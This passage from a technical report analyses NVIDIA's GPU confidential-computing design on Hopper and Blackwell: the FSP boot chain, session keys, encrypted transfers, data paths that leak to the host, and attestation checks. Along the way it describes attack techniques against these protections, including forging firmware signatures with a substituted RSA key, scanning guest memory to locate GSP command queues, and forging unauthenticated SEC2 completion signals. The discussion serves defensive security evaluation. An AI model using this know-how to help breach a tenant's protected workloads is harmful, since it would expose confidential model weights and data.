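| FRTS region in server memory | 12 | Address and size, used only by systems without separate GPU memory |
| FRTS region in GPU memory | 12 | Position, counted back from the end of memory, and size |
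| Hash | 48 | SHA-384 hash |
| Public key | 384 | 3,072-bit RSA key |
| Signature | 384 | 3,072-bit RSA signature |
| Boot arguments address | 8 | Where GSP-FMC's instructions are in the server's memory |

The version numbers come from Hubbard (2026), in *[PATCH v13 5/9] gpu*, a change to the same driver. The FRTS fields give the FSP the location for the power-management data. On Ampere, a separate FWSEC command does this.

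NVIDIA's signature cannot cover the boot arguments, because NVIDIA signs GSP-FMC when it prepares the driver package, and the driver writes the arguments each time it starts the GPU. The arguments point GSP-FMC to a description of GSP-RM and the amount of memory GSP-RM needs. The GPU has to be able to read them, so the host can probably change them too. GSP-FMC therefore has to treat every address and size as untrusted. If it accepted a bad size, it might write outside its buffer, the kind of error that SPARK's proofs can rule out.

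#### Building the header

Each message to the FSP starts with two 32-bit words. The first belongs to MCTP, a standard protocol for messages between components inside a computer. The second is NVIDIA's own and identifies the type of message.

In the MCTP word, bit 31 marks the start of a message and bit 30 marks the end. Bits 29 and 28 hold a sequence number, and bits 23 to 16 identify the sender. A Chain of Trust message fits in one packet, which is both the start and the end, so bits 31 and 30 are 1. The sequence number and sender are zero:

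2³¹ + 2³⁰ = 0x80000000 + 0x40000000 = 0xC0000000

The "0x" means that the number is in base 16, where each digit stands for four bits.

NVIDIA's word has three fields. Bits 6 to 0 contain 0x7E, the code for a message format defined by a PCI hardware vendor. Bits 23 to 8 contain 0x10DE, NVIDIA's vendor number, and bits 31 to 24 contain the message type, which is 0x14 for Chain of Trust. To put each value in its place, the driver shifts the vendor number left by 8 bits and the type by 24:

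0x14000000 + 0x0010DE00 + 0x0000007E = 0x1410DE7E

A message about the GPU's settings has type 0x13, which makes its second word 0x1310DE7E. The FSP's replies have type 0x15. Each reply repeats the original command's type and adds an error code, which is zero on success.

Nova checks these values but does not look for a signature on the reply, so a host that can alter the traffic could forge a success message. This would not give the host a working GPU-CC session, but a tenant still cannot treat "boot completed" as evidence of anything.

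### What stops an attacker from sending another public key

The message contains the public key that the FSP uses to check the signature, so an attacker could try to supply a different one. An RSA public key consists of a large number n and an exponent e. To check a signature s on a file F, the FSP computes sᵉ mod n and compares the result with the hash H(F). This description omits some standard padding.

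An attacker can generate a new key with modulus n′ and a matching private exponent d, then sign malicious firmware F′ by computing s′ = H(F′)ᵈ mod n′. When the FSP computes (s′)ᵉ mod n′, it gets H(F′), so the signature passes the check. The check proves only that the signature matches the key in the message.

The FSP must therefore know in advance which keys to accept. Chip designers usually store a hash of the permitted key in the boot ROM or in fuses. The chip hashes the key it receives, compares the result with the stored value, and rejects the message if they differ. A SHA-384 hash takes up 48 bytes, while the key takes up 384.

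The public sources do not describe how the FSP recognizes a trusted public key. According to the kernel documentation, the FSP checks the signature against "the provided public key and hash", but the documentation does not mention a stored key. Nova copies the hash, key and signature out of the GSP-FMC file. Gu and colleagues report that a trusted authority has to sign all the firmware, but not how the GPU recognizes that authority's key. NVIDIA almost certainly stores a key or its hash in the chip, since otherwise anyone could sign firmware for it. This is an inference that a reviewer should ask NVIDIA to confirm.

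If the FSP checked the signature against the hash in the message but never hashed the image itself, an attacker could send malicious firmware along with the genuine hash, key and signature. Any competent design would hash the copied image, but the documentation does not specify this either.

A researcher with an H100 and a modified open-source driver could test both points:

- To test the key, the researcher would sign an altered GSP-FMC with a new key and see whether the FSP returns an error.
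- To test the hash, the researcher would send an altered image with NVIDIA's original hash, key and signature.

In each case, the same driver should first start the genuine image, to rule out a mistake in the message. A rejection would then be good evidence that the check exists, but the check could still have a subtler bug, or an attacker could glitch the chip so that it skips the comparison.

Measured boot provides some protection if the signature check fails. The GPU derives its AK partly from firmware measurements, so a different GSP-FMC should produce a different key and measurements that do not match NVIDIA's. This works only if the GPU measures GSP-FMC before running it and stores the result where GSP-FMC cannot change it.

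### How the GPU stores its settings

The FSP also gives access to the GPU's settings, which NVIDIA calls knobs. They include confidential computing mode, memory error correction, NVLink and support for sharing the GPU among virtual machines. Each knob has a number, an active value for the current boot and a persistent value for the next one.

Nova reads one knob, number 0x29, to check whether the GPU should support sharing. It sends a four-byte request: 0x0C for "read", 0x02 for "active value", 0x29 for the knob, and an unused zero. The FSP replies with a 16-bit number, where 0 means off and 1 means on. Nova treats any other value as an error.

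GPU-CC mode uses the same pair of values. Suppose the host's owner turns it on for a GPU that has been running without it:

| Moment | Persistent value | Active value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change | Off | Off |
| After the owner changes the setting | On | Off |
| After the GPU resets | On | On |

According to Gu and colleagues, the setting is stored in an EEPROM, a small rewritable memory chip attached to the GPU. The kernel documentation places it in InfoROM, which is probably the same storage. It is less clear whether the FSP or SEC2 applies the setting, because NVIDIA's 2023 talk and its patents differ on this, as they do on attestation.

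The reset lets the GPU set up its firewalls before the host can reach it over PCIe. If the mode could change while the GPU was running, the host might have altered registers or memory beforehand and kept some control afterwards. The reset also protects a tenant when the owner turns the mode off, because it wipes the keys and memory before the host can read them.

A tenant could read the active value from the FSP, but the host controls the channel that carries the response. So the tenant needs the signed attestation report to establish that the mode is on.

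### Where the accounts conflict

#### Which processor verifies GSP-RM

Gu and colleagues give two different descriptions of what validates GSP-RM. In their overview of the processors, the driver sends both GSP-FMC and GSP-RM to the FSP, which validates the signatures and launches GSP-RM. In their step-by-step account of the boot, GSP-FMC validates GSP-RM.

The step-by-step account is almost certainly correct. The kernel documentation matches it, and the Chain of Trust message has fields for only one image address and one signature, both for GSP-FMC. The overview may be leaving out steps, since the FSP does authenticate GSP-RM indirectly.

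The distinction affects how NVIDIA could fix a flaw. If the flaw were in GSP-FMC's check on GSP-RM, NVIDIA could fix it with a new driver package, but would also have to stop GPUs from accepting the old GSP-FMC. A flaw in the FSP's firmware would require an update to the board's flash memory, and NVIDIA could not fix a flaw in the FSP's boot ROM.

#### What FMC stands for

"First Mutable Code" is a better expansion of FMC than "Falcon Microcontroller". FMC is a file with a hash and a signature that the FSP verifies and runs, which would make no sense for a microcontroller. It is the first changeable code to run on the GSP, after the boot ROM. The FSP's firmware is also changeable and runs earlier, so FMC is not the first changeable code on the GPU.

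The driver's comments are not always reliable about such details. For example, a comment in Nova gives the boot sequence as "FMC, then FSP, then GSP", but the FSP must be running before it can verify FMC.

#### Whether SEC2 helps to boot Blackwell

According to the kernel documentation and Nova's source code, SEC2 plays no part in this boot on Hopper and Blackwell. But Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver that can start the GSP through SEC2 on Blackwell and later GPUs, by a process similar to the FSP's. They suggest that NVIDIA is moving responsibility for early boot to SEC2.

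Another explanation, suggested by error logs from GPU owners, is that different Blackwell chips start in different ways. *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, a 2026 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, includes a log from a broken DGX Spark, a small desktop computer whose GB10 chip combines a CPU with a Blackwell GPU. The log names a driver function called ksec2PrepareBootCommands_GB20B, whose suffix identifies the chip it serves. The driver calls this function while trying to start the GSP, so SEC2 clearly takes part in the boot on that machine.

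Discrete Blackwell cards appear to use the FSP. In *[580.105.08] [Redhat 9.6] RTX Pro 6000 Workstation*, the log of a failing workstation card shows the driver waiting for the FSP, and the names of the functions involved include GB100, a data-centre Blackwell chip. So the kernel documentation is probably right about data-centre cards, and Gu and colleagues are right that NVIDIA's driver contains a route through SEC2. But the evidence for a general move to SEC2 is weak, because the only machine in these logs that uses that route is a desktop computer with an integrated chip.

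SEC2 has to start before the GPU can accept encrypted work, even on data-centre cards. "No SEC2 involvement" means only that SEC2 does not help start the GSP.

Nova's 2026 code for the FSP covers Hopper and Blackwell but contains no reference to Rubin, so it is unclear whether Rubin boots the same way.

### How a failed boot appears

If any stage fails, the driver stops trying to initialize the GPU. The command nvidia-smi, which normally lists the GPUs in a machine, prints "No devices were found". The card may still show up on the PCIe bus, and a workstation card may still display the computer's startup screen. The system log usually shows how far the boot got, often with a numbered NVIDIA error called an Xid.

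| Stage | What the log contains |
| --- | --- |
| FSP startup | Xid 143, with an error "while polling for FSP boot complete" |
| GSP-FMC | "Fatal GSP-FMC Error", followed by an error code |
| GSP-RM | Xid 119, after seven seconds without the message GSP_INIT_DONE |
| SEC2, on the DGX Spark | "SEC2 secure boot partition timed out" |

Nova checks the FSP's status register every 10 milliseconds for up to five seconds. An earlier version of the code, *[PATCH v9 19/31] gpu*, uses 0xFF as the value for success. The failing workstation card logged 0x13, probably from the same register, and the driver could not read the card's video BIOS version.

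The GSP-FMC error comes from another Blackwell workstation card, described in the forum thread *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Dell 1028:204B*. Its owner tried it in two very different computers, with drivers from three release branches, and got the same error code in both. That makes a fault in the card or its stored firmware more likely than a fault in either computer. The GSP-RM failure comes from a DGX Spark, described in the thread *DGX Spark GB10*. The fault remained after the owner reinstalled the operating system and firmware, and NVIDIA's support staff had already said that this would probably mean a hardware fault.

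These messages do not distinguish a rejected signature from a broken chip. None of the owners reported tampering with the firmware, so their logs are not a test of the signature checks. A GPU that boots normally with outdated firmware or with GPU-CC turned off logs no error.

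## Checking the encrypted session and what it leaves exposed

Once the GSP is running, the driver in the CVM negotiates encryption keys with it. Encryption with these keys appears to protect bulk data such as model weights, but it does not hide everything about that data. The host can also still see when some commands arrive and finish.

### Agreeing on a master secret

The driver and the GSP set up their keys through SPDM, the protocol that also carries attestation reports. The driver sends the requests and a program on the GSP answers them. NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module*, a source file from the open driver, contains the driver's side of the exchange:

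1. The driver and the GSP compare protocol versions, features and algorithms. The driver accepts only one configuration, which prevents the host from steering them towards a weaker cipher.
2. The driver fetches the GPU's certificates.
3. The two sides perform a Diffie–Hellman exchange.
4. Each side derives a master secret from the result.
5. The driver copies the master secret out of its SPDM library and wipes the library's copy, so no other code can request it later.

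The driver allows one such session and never retries a failed message. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud add that the driver can load only once each time the GPU boots. Reloading it would require a reset that wipes the GPU's memory, so tenants keep it loaded even when no program is using the GPU.

It is unclear how much code is running on the GSP when it generates its half of the keys, because Gu and colleagues place the SPDM session before GSP-RM launches in one passage and after it in another.

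The source file also replaces the SPDM library's certificate check with a function that always reports success. According to a comment, a separate program, the verifier, has to check the certificates. Until it does, the host could be posing as a genuine GPU at the other end of the encrypted session. CUDA programs cannot use the GPU until software in the CVM marks it as ready, so a tenant who waits for the verifier's result before marking it does not expose any weights.

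An encrypted session does not show that the GPU's protections are on. NVIDIA's "Devtools" mode for developers turns them off while the driver keeps using the same data paths. The attestation report records which mode the GPU is in.

### The 44 session keys

Both sides use the master secret to derive a separate key for each job, usually with a key-derivation function, K = KDF(S, label), where S is the master secret and the label names the key. Both sides know S and the labels, so they can compute the same keys without sending them. Someone who learns one key cannot feasibly work out S or the other keys.

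Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys on an H100:

| Processor | What the keys protect | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSP | Management commands and replies, with one key for each direction | 2 |
| GSP | Small memory transfers to and from the driver | 2 |
| GSP | Two types of memory-fault report sent to the CPU | 2 |
| SEC2 | Commands and data from applications and from kernel drivers | 4 |
| SEC2 | Commands to wipe memory | 2 |
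| Copy engines | 8 engines × 2 directions × 2 privilege levels | 32 |
| **Total** | | **44** |

The two privilege levels are user mode, for applications, and kernel mode, for drivers. An application that leaks its keys does not expose the drivers' traffic. Applications are less well separated from each other, because all user-mode channels on one copy engine share the same keys. This matters little if the tenant trusts every program in the CVM.

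### How model weights reach the GPU

The copy engines use AES-GCM, a cipher that both hides data and detects changes to it. It takes a key K, a number called the initialization vector (IV) and the plaintext P, and produces a ciphertext C and a short tag T:

(C, T) = Encrypt(K, IV, P)

The receiver needs the same key and IV. If anyone has changed the ciphertext, the tag does not match and the receiver rejects the message.

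Suppose a tenant has model weights in the CVM's private memory and wants to load them onto the GPU. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud and Gu and colleagues, the transfer works as follows:

1. NVIDIA's software in the CVM encrypts a piece of the weights with the copy engine's key for data going to the GPU.
2. It writes the ciphertext and tag to a staging buffer, which is another name for the bounce buffer in shared memory. The host can read and change this buffer.
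3. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe.
4. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the data and places the weights in the CPR.
5. The GPU returns an encrypted completion signal. The CVM checks the signal and can then reuse the buffer.

Data going the other way follows the same steps in reverse. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* confirmed part of this by monitoring the cryptographic library inside a CVM. While a GPU sent the CVM 8.25 GiB of data, the library made 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB, about half a megabyte each.

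#### How counters stop replay

The host could record a valid message and resend it later, perhaps to replace new data with old. The IV prevents this because both sides increase it after every message. Suppose the CVM encrypts a piece of the weights with IV 41. The GPU decrypts it with IV 41, and both sides move to 42. If the host then resends the same ciphertext, the GPU tries to decrypt it with IV 42, the tag does not match, and the GPU rejects it. The same check catches dropped or reordered messages.

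Each channel has its own counters, but channels on the same copy engine share keys, so NVIDIA has to make sure that two channels never use the same IV with the same key. If they did, the host could combine the two ciphertexts to obtain P₁ ⊕ P₂, the bitwise XOR of the plaintexts. Anyone who knew P₁ could then recover P₂. Gu and colleagues do not describe how NVIDIA prevents this reuse, so a reviewer should check it.

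### The PCIe firewall and the register scan

Encrypting transfers would achieve little if the host could read the GPU's memory directly. A PCIe device normally gives the CPU this access through address windows called base address registers (BARs). On an H100, BAR0 maps the GPU's control registers and BAR2 maps its memory. In GPU-CC mode, a firewall blocks access to the CPR, and the BAR0 decoupler hides most of the registers.

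Gu and colleagues tested the decoupler by reading all 16 MB of BAR0 four bytes at a time, first with GPU-CC off and then with it on. Each pass took 4,194,304 reads.

| What the read returned | GPU-CC off | GPU-CC on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 reads) |
| Zero | About 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of readable values fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. This is good evidence that the decoupler works, but the host may still be able to read more than 1,042 registers, because a register that contains zero looks the same as a hidden one. The program only read from the registers, so it did not test which ones the host can still write to.

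The host needs some access, for example to reset the GPU. But NVIDIA does not publish a list of the GPU's registers, and outsiders cannot tell what most of the 1,042 values mean. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what these registers do and why the host needs them.

### How SEC2 starts protected work

The firewall also keeps NVIDIA's own driver from writing to the CPR, which complicates how the driver gives the GPU work. On an ordinary GPU, the driver writes commands into a block of memory called a pushbuffer, adds the buffer's address to a queue, and moves a pointer to signal new work. When the GPU finishes, it increases a number called a semaphore, which the driver checks repeatedly.

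In GPU-CC mode, the queue and its pointer must be inside the CPR, or the host could change them. The driver cannot write there, so an engine inside the GPU must set them up, and that engine must be able to recognize the driver's commands.

SEC2 authenticates the driver's commands with an HMAC, a tag computed from a message and a secret key. The driver computes the tag for its commands and puts both in shared memory. SEC2 recomputes the tag and runs the commands only if the two tags match. The host can therefore read the commands but cannot change them without SEC2 detecting it. Gu and colleagues found that the commands follow a fixed pattern and contain no secrets, so reading them reveals little. They are also short. According to a comment in NVIDIA's driver source, SEC2 accepts at most 64 entries in each signed stream, and the driver never needs more than ten.

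Unified virtual memory (UVM), the part of NVIDIA's software that moves data between CPU and GPU memory automatically, uses SEC2 to set up 16 protected channels. After that, each job runs without SEC2:

1. The driver encrypts the job's commands and leaves them in a staging buffer, along with encrypted instructions for launching them.
2. A fixed command already inside the CPR decrypts the launch instructions.
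3. The launch instructions decrypt the job's commands and start them on another copy engine.
4. A partner channel resets the first one for its next job.

The 16 channels keep their queues and pointers in the CPR and encrypt their completion signals. SEC2's own channel is less protected because its queue, pointer and semaphore are in shared memory as plaintext. The host could point SEC2 at different commands, although SEC2 would reject any without a valid tag. An older command that the driver signed might still pass unless the tag also covers a counter. Gu and colleagues do not report whether it does.

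An earlier version of the paper, by Gu and colleagues, treated this attack as denial of service, which is outside the threat model. The MLSys version classifies it as a confirmed leak with a possible, low-risk effect on integrity.

### Wiping memory and the unprotected completion signal

SEC2 also wipes GPU memory when a program releases it. The driver divides a large area into chunks and signs a command to overwrite each one with zeros. SEC2 checks the HMAC, clears the memory and updates a semaphore after each chunk. After the last chunk, it flushes the caches so no copy of the old data remains there.

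SEC2 cannot encrypt on Hopper, and none of the 44 keys protects messages from SEC2 to the CPU. SEC2's semaphores therefore reach shared memory in plaintext and without an authentication tag. Whoever controls the host can monitor them to learn when the driver is releasing memory, or forge one so that the driver treats SEC2's work as finished.

A signal needs only a tag to expose tampering, so the inability to encrypt does not fully explain why the host can forge one. SEC2 already computes HMACs to check the driver's commands, so in principle it could sign its replies too. Gu and colleagues could not find a reason for the design and ask NVIDIA to clarify it.

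The damage from a forged signal is probably limited. The driver might give uncleared memory to another program, but that program would be in the same CVM and the data would stay inside the CPR. A tenant is exposed mainly when it runs programs that do not trust each other in one CVM. The wipe between tenants does not depend on these signals, because the GPU's firmware performs it at reset.

Newer drivers reserve two keys for memory-wiping commands, while older ones reused a general SEC2 key. One of the new keys signs the commands. The other is for encryption and isn't used yet, which suggests that NVIDIA may plan to encrypt these commands too.

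### What the six data paths expose

Gu and colleagues identified six routes that data takes between the CVM and an H100, and assessed each for confidentiality and integrity. Their server had eight H100s and AMD processors, but they tested one GPU at a time in a CVM with 64 GB of memory. They used NVIDIA driver versions 550 and 570, so newer drivers may behave differently.

| Data path | Confidentiality | Integrity | What the host can see or change |
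| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commands to the GSP | Confirmed leak | Possible, low risk | Queue positions and message headers |
| Unified virtual memory | Confirmed leak | Possible, low risk | SEC2's queue, pointer and semaphore |
| Memory wiping | Confirmed leak | Possible, low risk | Wipe commands and completion signals |
| Memory transfers with the GSP | Possible leak, low risk | No problem found | Approximate size, from timing |
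| Memory faults | Possible leak, low risk | No problem found | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| CUDA | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

#### Commands to the GSP

The kernel driver's commands to GSP-RM pass through queues in shared memory. The driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves its header in plaintext. The header includes a sequence number and the number of queue slots the command takes up. An observer can often infer the type of a command that takes up more than one slot.

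The host first has to find the queues in the CVM's memory. Their locations are in a 129-entry table that starts at the beginning of a 4,096-byte page, and the table's first entry is its own address. An attacker can therefore look for the table by checking whether each page starts with that page's own address. A CVM with 64 GB of memory has about 17 million pages to check, which is easy for a computer. Slides from the MLSys talk by Gu and colleagues show the search condition and the plaintext headers that the researchers read from the hypervisor.

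The host can also change the pointers that mark the next command to read or write. Gu and colleagues warn that this could make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands, but they do not report a successful attack. If the GSP uses counters as the copy engines do, a repeated command would fail to decrypt and the attack would only interrupt the session. The leaked data shows how the driver manages the GPU but does not include weights or prompts.

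#### Timing and memory faults

The driver also exchanges small blocks of data with the GSP. Gu and colleagues timed all 4,394 of these transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) during the life of one CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The host could therefore tell large transfers from small ones. NVIDIA could prevent this by making every transfer take the same time or by adding random delays.

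The researchers wrote a program that deliberately caused memory faults by accessing memory incorrectly. The GSP encrypted each fault report before sending it to the CVM, but a register the host could still read contained a pointer that moved whenever a new report arrived. Gu and colleagues consider this low risk because faults are rare. That is reasonable for a program that keeps its data on the GPU. But a program that relies on UVM to fetch data as needed may cause many more faults, which would give the host a better record of its activity.

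#### CUDA

The sixth path matters most to a tenant because CUDA handles the weights, prompts and calculations. Gu and colleagues could see the CUDA library obtain keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, but because the library is closed, they could not follow most of what it did with them. They describe the protection each kind of data should have, but label this account speculation.

In the NVIDIA Developer Forums thread *About CE and SEC2*, a user asked how the copy engines and SEC2 work together on an H100. NVIDIA replied that these are internal names for hardware it does not document further, and referred the user to the general white paper.

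It is unclear what route a CUDA program takes to start a calculation. In the Blackwell benchmark, each launch took 15.7 microseconds with GPU-CC on and 3.45 microseconds with it off, and the benchmark attributed the difference to encrypted commands sent to the GSP. But Gu and colleagues report that only the kernel driver communicates with the GSP, and that CUDA launches work without involving the kernel driver. The cause of the delay is therefore less certain than the benchmark suggests.

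Researchers have reconstructed neural networks by observing unencrypted memory and PCIe traffic. Encryption makes this much harder, but the host may still learn something from the size and timing of transfers. For example, a GPU running a language model often sends each new token (a word or part of a word) back to the CPU as soon as it is generated. The host might then be able to count the tokens and measure the time between them without reading them.

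The owner of a test machine could check part of the CUDA path without its source code by loading weights that contain a distinctive pattern, running the model, and searching shared memory for the pattern from the hypervisor. Finding it would prove a serious leak. Failing to find it would be good evidence that CUDA encrypts the weights, but would not show whether it also protects launch settings and queue pointers.

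#### NVIDIA's response

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. They recommend encrypting the queue headers and SEC2's queue, pointer and semaphore. Their paper and slides don't mention a reply, a fix or an explanation of the open registers. The separate keys for wiping memory show that NVIDIA has been changing this part of the system, but they don't show that the report prompted the changes.

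### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

A large model may need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's 2023 slides describe how this would work securely on Hopper. One GPU would encrypt the data and send it to an unprotected part of the second GPU's memory, and the second GPU would decrypt it into its CPR.

Protected PCIe, the mode NVIDIA later released for multi-GPU jobs on Hopper, requires driver version 570 or later. It does not encrypt NVLink traffic. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA made this choice for performance reasons. An attacker who can tap the NVLink connections or the switches between them may therefore be able to read or alter the data.

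Blackwell adds encryption on NVLink itself, and the June 2026 benchmark found it working on a server with eight B200 GPUs. With GPU-CC on, copying data between GPUs was 11% to 12% slower with the copy engines and about 18% slower with the compute engines. The median delay for a small write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Throughput for a common operation that combines results from several GPUs fell from 185 to 156 GB/s. The benchmark reports this as a 10% loss, but the drop is about 16%.

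These tests measured the performance overhead of encryption and did not try to break it. Gu and colleagues tested only the H100, so there is no equivalent study of what Blackwell exposes.

### Direct access to the CVM's memory

Trusted I/O would remove the need for staging buffers by letting the GPU read and write the CVM's private memory directly. It needs support from the CPU as well as the GPU, which Intel calls TDX Connect and AMD calls SEV-TIO. In outline, it works as follows:

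1. A trusted component on the CPU side uses SPDM to check the GPU's identity and measurements.
2. The CVM receives the evidence and decides whether to accept the GPU.
3. The CPU's memory-protection hardware then lets that GPU reach the CVM's private memory, while continuing to block other devices.
4. The CPU and GPU encrypt the PCIe traffic between them in hardware.

A standard called TDISP governs how the GPU joins and leaves the CVM in this way.

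Trusted I/O could close several of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found. NVIDIA's programmers currently have to decide which data to encrypt before it enters shared memory, and the host can read anything they miss. With trusted I/O, the queues and semaphores could stay in private memory. Someone tapping the PCIe link might still learn something from the amount and timing of the traffic.

It would also make transfers faster. In the Blackwell benchmark, software encryption for each GPU ran on a single CPU core and moved about 10 GB/s at best. In another of its tests, data moved from the CVM to the GPU at only 3.5 GB/s, compared with 51.6 GB/s with GPU-CC off. At those speeds, loading a 140 GB model would take about 40 seconds instead of three. The weights then stay on the GPU, so the delay occurs only when the tenant loads the model.

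The hardware is ahead of the software, as the versions released during 2026 show:

| Software | State of trusted I/O |
| --- | --- |
| NVIDIA driver 590 | Hopper and Blackwell both still use staging buffers |
| Linux 6.19 (February 2026) | First support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication |
| NVIDIA driver 595.71.05 with Linux 7.0.9 (tested June 2026) | The GPU still uses staging buffers, and TDISP support has not shipped |

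A tenant renting a Blackwell GPU at the end of 2026 should assume that its data still passes through staging buffers, unless the release notes for the installed driver state otherwise. Trusted I/O needs support from the CPU, the hypervisor and NVIDIA's driver as well as the Linux kernel.

GPU-CC also prevents GPUs from exchanging data directly with a network card, as they normally can. Jobs that span several servers therefore have to send data through the CVM and its staging buffers at both ends until both the GPU and the network card support TDISP.

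## Verifying a GPU's attestation report

Before loading any weights, a tenant should have a verifier check the GPU's signed attestation report. NVIDIA publishes a verifier in nvtrust, its open-source collection of attestation tools, and runs another as an online service.

### The procedure step by step

Gu and colleagues followed the verifier as it checked an H100, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that it records. Together they give this sequence:

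1. The verifier chooses a new random number, called a nonce.
2. It fetches five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver.
3. It discards the root certificate that came from the driver and uses its own copy.
4. It checks the signature on each certificate and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them.
5. It sends the nonce to the GPU, which returns a signed report containing the same nonce.
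6. It checks the report's signature and nonce, and confirms that the report matches the firmware ID in the GPU's certificate.
7. It reads the driver and video BIOS versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's manifests for those versions, and checks the manifests' signatures.
8. It compares the measurements in the report with those in the manifests.
9. If everything matches, software in the CVM can mark the GPU as ready for work.

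Without the nonce, the host could save a report made while the GPU was in a good state and present it later. The nonce in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* instructions is 32 bytes long, so it has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many for the host to collect a report for each one in advance.

Marking the GPU as ready protects the tenant from its own mistakes, but it gives a remote customer no evidence, because the attestation report does not record whether the GPU is ready. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an evaluation of H100s on Google Cloud by the security firm CENSUS, found that the tenant has to repeat this step after every reboot.

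### The certificate chain

Each certificate vouches for the key that signed the certificate in the row above it:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Key that signs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attestation | GPU | The GPU's Device Identity Key |
| Device Identity | GPU | NVIDIA's Provisioner key |
| Provisioner | Driver | NVIDIA's Model key |
| Model | Driver | NVIDIA's Root key |
| Root | The verifier's own copy | NVIDIA's Root key |

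The verifier needs its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate because an attacker could create a root key, build the other four certificates from it, and supply all five. Every signature in that chain would be valid, and only a comparison with NVIDIA's real root would expose the fraud. A tampered verifier could contain the attacker's root, so the tenant must get the verifier from a trustworthy source.

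The verifier checks for revocation with the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard way to ask an issuer whether a certificate is still good. The host carries the CVM's network traffic, so it could save a "good" answer and replay it after NVIDIA revokes the certificate. The verifier prevents this by putting a nonce in each OCSP request. The host can also block the request, so the tenant should treat a missing answer as a failure.

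NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, normally a suspension that the issuer can lift. If a certificate is on hold, the verifier includes a warning in its results, and the tenant has to decide whether to accept the GPU.

### The identity key and the attestation key

NVIDIA says the Device Identity Key (DIK) it fuses into each GPU is part of a 384-bit elliptic-curve key pair. The DIK signs the certificate for the Attestation Key (AK), and the AK signs the attestation reports.

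Gu and colleagues describe the AK only as a mixture of a fused secret and certain firmware measurements. The exact formula is not public. DICE, an industry standard for device identity that appears in a glossary of NVIDIA's networking documentation, uses a similar method. In outline:

seed = HMAC(s, H(F))

AK pair = KeyGen(seed)

Here s is the fused secret, F is the firmware, and KeyGen is a fixed procedure that turns a seed into a private and public key. The same firmware on the same GPU always produces the same AK. Changing even one bit of F changes the hash H(F), and therefore the seed and the AK. Someone who knows the old AK cannot calculate the new one without s.

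A new AK does not make verification fail by itself, because the GPU can use the DIK to certify the new key too. The benefit appears when someone steals an AK. Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in firmware version 1, copies the key AK₁, and wants to pretend that the GPU now runs the repaired version 2. The attacker can sign any report with AK₁, but the certificate for AK₁ contains the firmware ID of version 1. There are two ways to fill in the false report:

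- If the report contains version 2's firmware ID, it does not match the certificate.
- If it contains version 1's firmware ID, it should not match NVIDIA's manifest for version 2.

Either way, a tenant that requires version 2 should reject the report. If the AK did not depend on the firmware, an attacker could keep using the stolen key after every update.

This protection depends on two conditions that outsiders cannot confirm. One is that the measurements used to derive the AK include the firmware that changed. In Gu and colleagues' account, the GPU loads and authenticates GSP-FMC before it derives the AK, which suggests that GSP-FMC is included, but GSP-RM may not be. If it is not, fixing only GSP-RM would leave the AK unchanged, and a stolen copy of the key would still work.

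The GPU must also keep the DIK out of reach of any firmware that an attacker might take over. An attacker who could use the DIK could certify their own key and attach any firmware ID to it.

### Comparing measurements with NVIDIA's manifests

A Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) is a signed file that lists the measurements NVIDIA expects for one version of its software. The verifier needs one manifest for the driver package and another for the video BIOS. Each manifest comes with a certificate chain, which the verifier completes with a second root certificate that it stores locally.

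The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a type, a size and a hash. According to CENSUS, the records cover the video BIOS, the GPU's fuses, and the firmware that the driver loads. A manifest can allow several values for one record. The two manifests must not both define a value for the same record, because it would be unclear which one the verifier should use.

The verifier's results also show whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is off. A tenant's policy should require both.

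The verifier uses the version numbers in the report to choose the manifests. It therefore compares old firmware with the manifest for that old version, and the measurements match. A GPU with outdated firmware can pass unless NVIDIA has revoked the manifest's certificate or the tenant sets a minimum version.

The report also does not cover the driver. The GPU measures the firmware that the driver delivers, but CENSUS points out that a malicious driver could load genuine firmware and then interfere with the encrypted session. The driver runs inside the CVM, so the evidence for it has to come from the CPU's attestation. One way is to use dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks every block of a disk against a known hash. The tenant can include that hash in the measurements the CPU reports.

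#### A report with one unexpected measurement

Suppose a tenant checks an H100 that uses driver 550.90.07. The nonce, certificates and signature are valid. For record 20, the manifest allows only a hash beginning 7a41, but the report contains one beginning c09e. All the other measurements match. (The record number and hashes are invented.)

The verifier reports a failure. The valid signature shows that the host did not alter the report on its way from the GPU. But the hash does not show how serious the difference is, because a single changed setting and a completely different program both produce an unrelated value. The tenant has to find out what record 20 measures. The first version of NVIDIA's remote results listed each mismatched record with its expected and actual values. The list for version 3.0 has only "success" or "fail" for the whole comparison.

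Genuine GPUs have failed in this way. According to an NVIDIA advisory, the company repairs some Hopper GPUs by setting fuses that permanently turn off faulty memory channels, which changes the GPUs' measurements. Drivers before 550.127.05 do not recognize the change as legitimate, so attestation fails even though nobody has tampered with the GPU.

The tenant in the example should withhold its weights, install driver 550.127.05 or later, and repeat the test. If the GPU passes, a memory repair probably caused the earlier failure. Modified firmware would also have produced a mismatch, so the advisory does not justify ignoring the failure.

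### Local and remote verification

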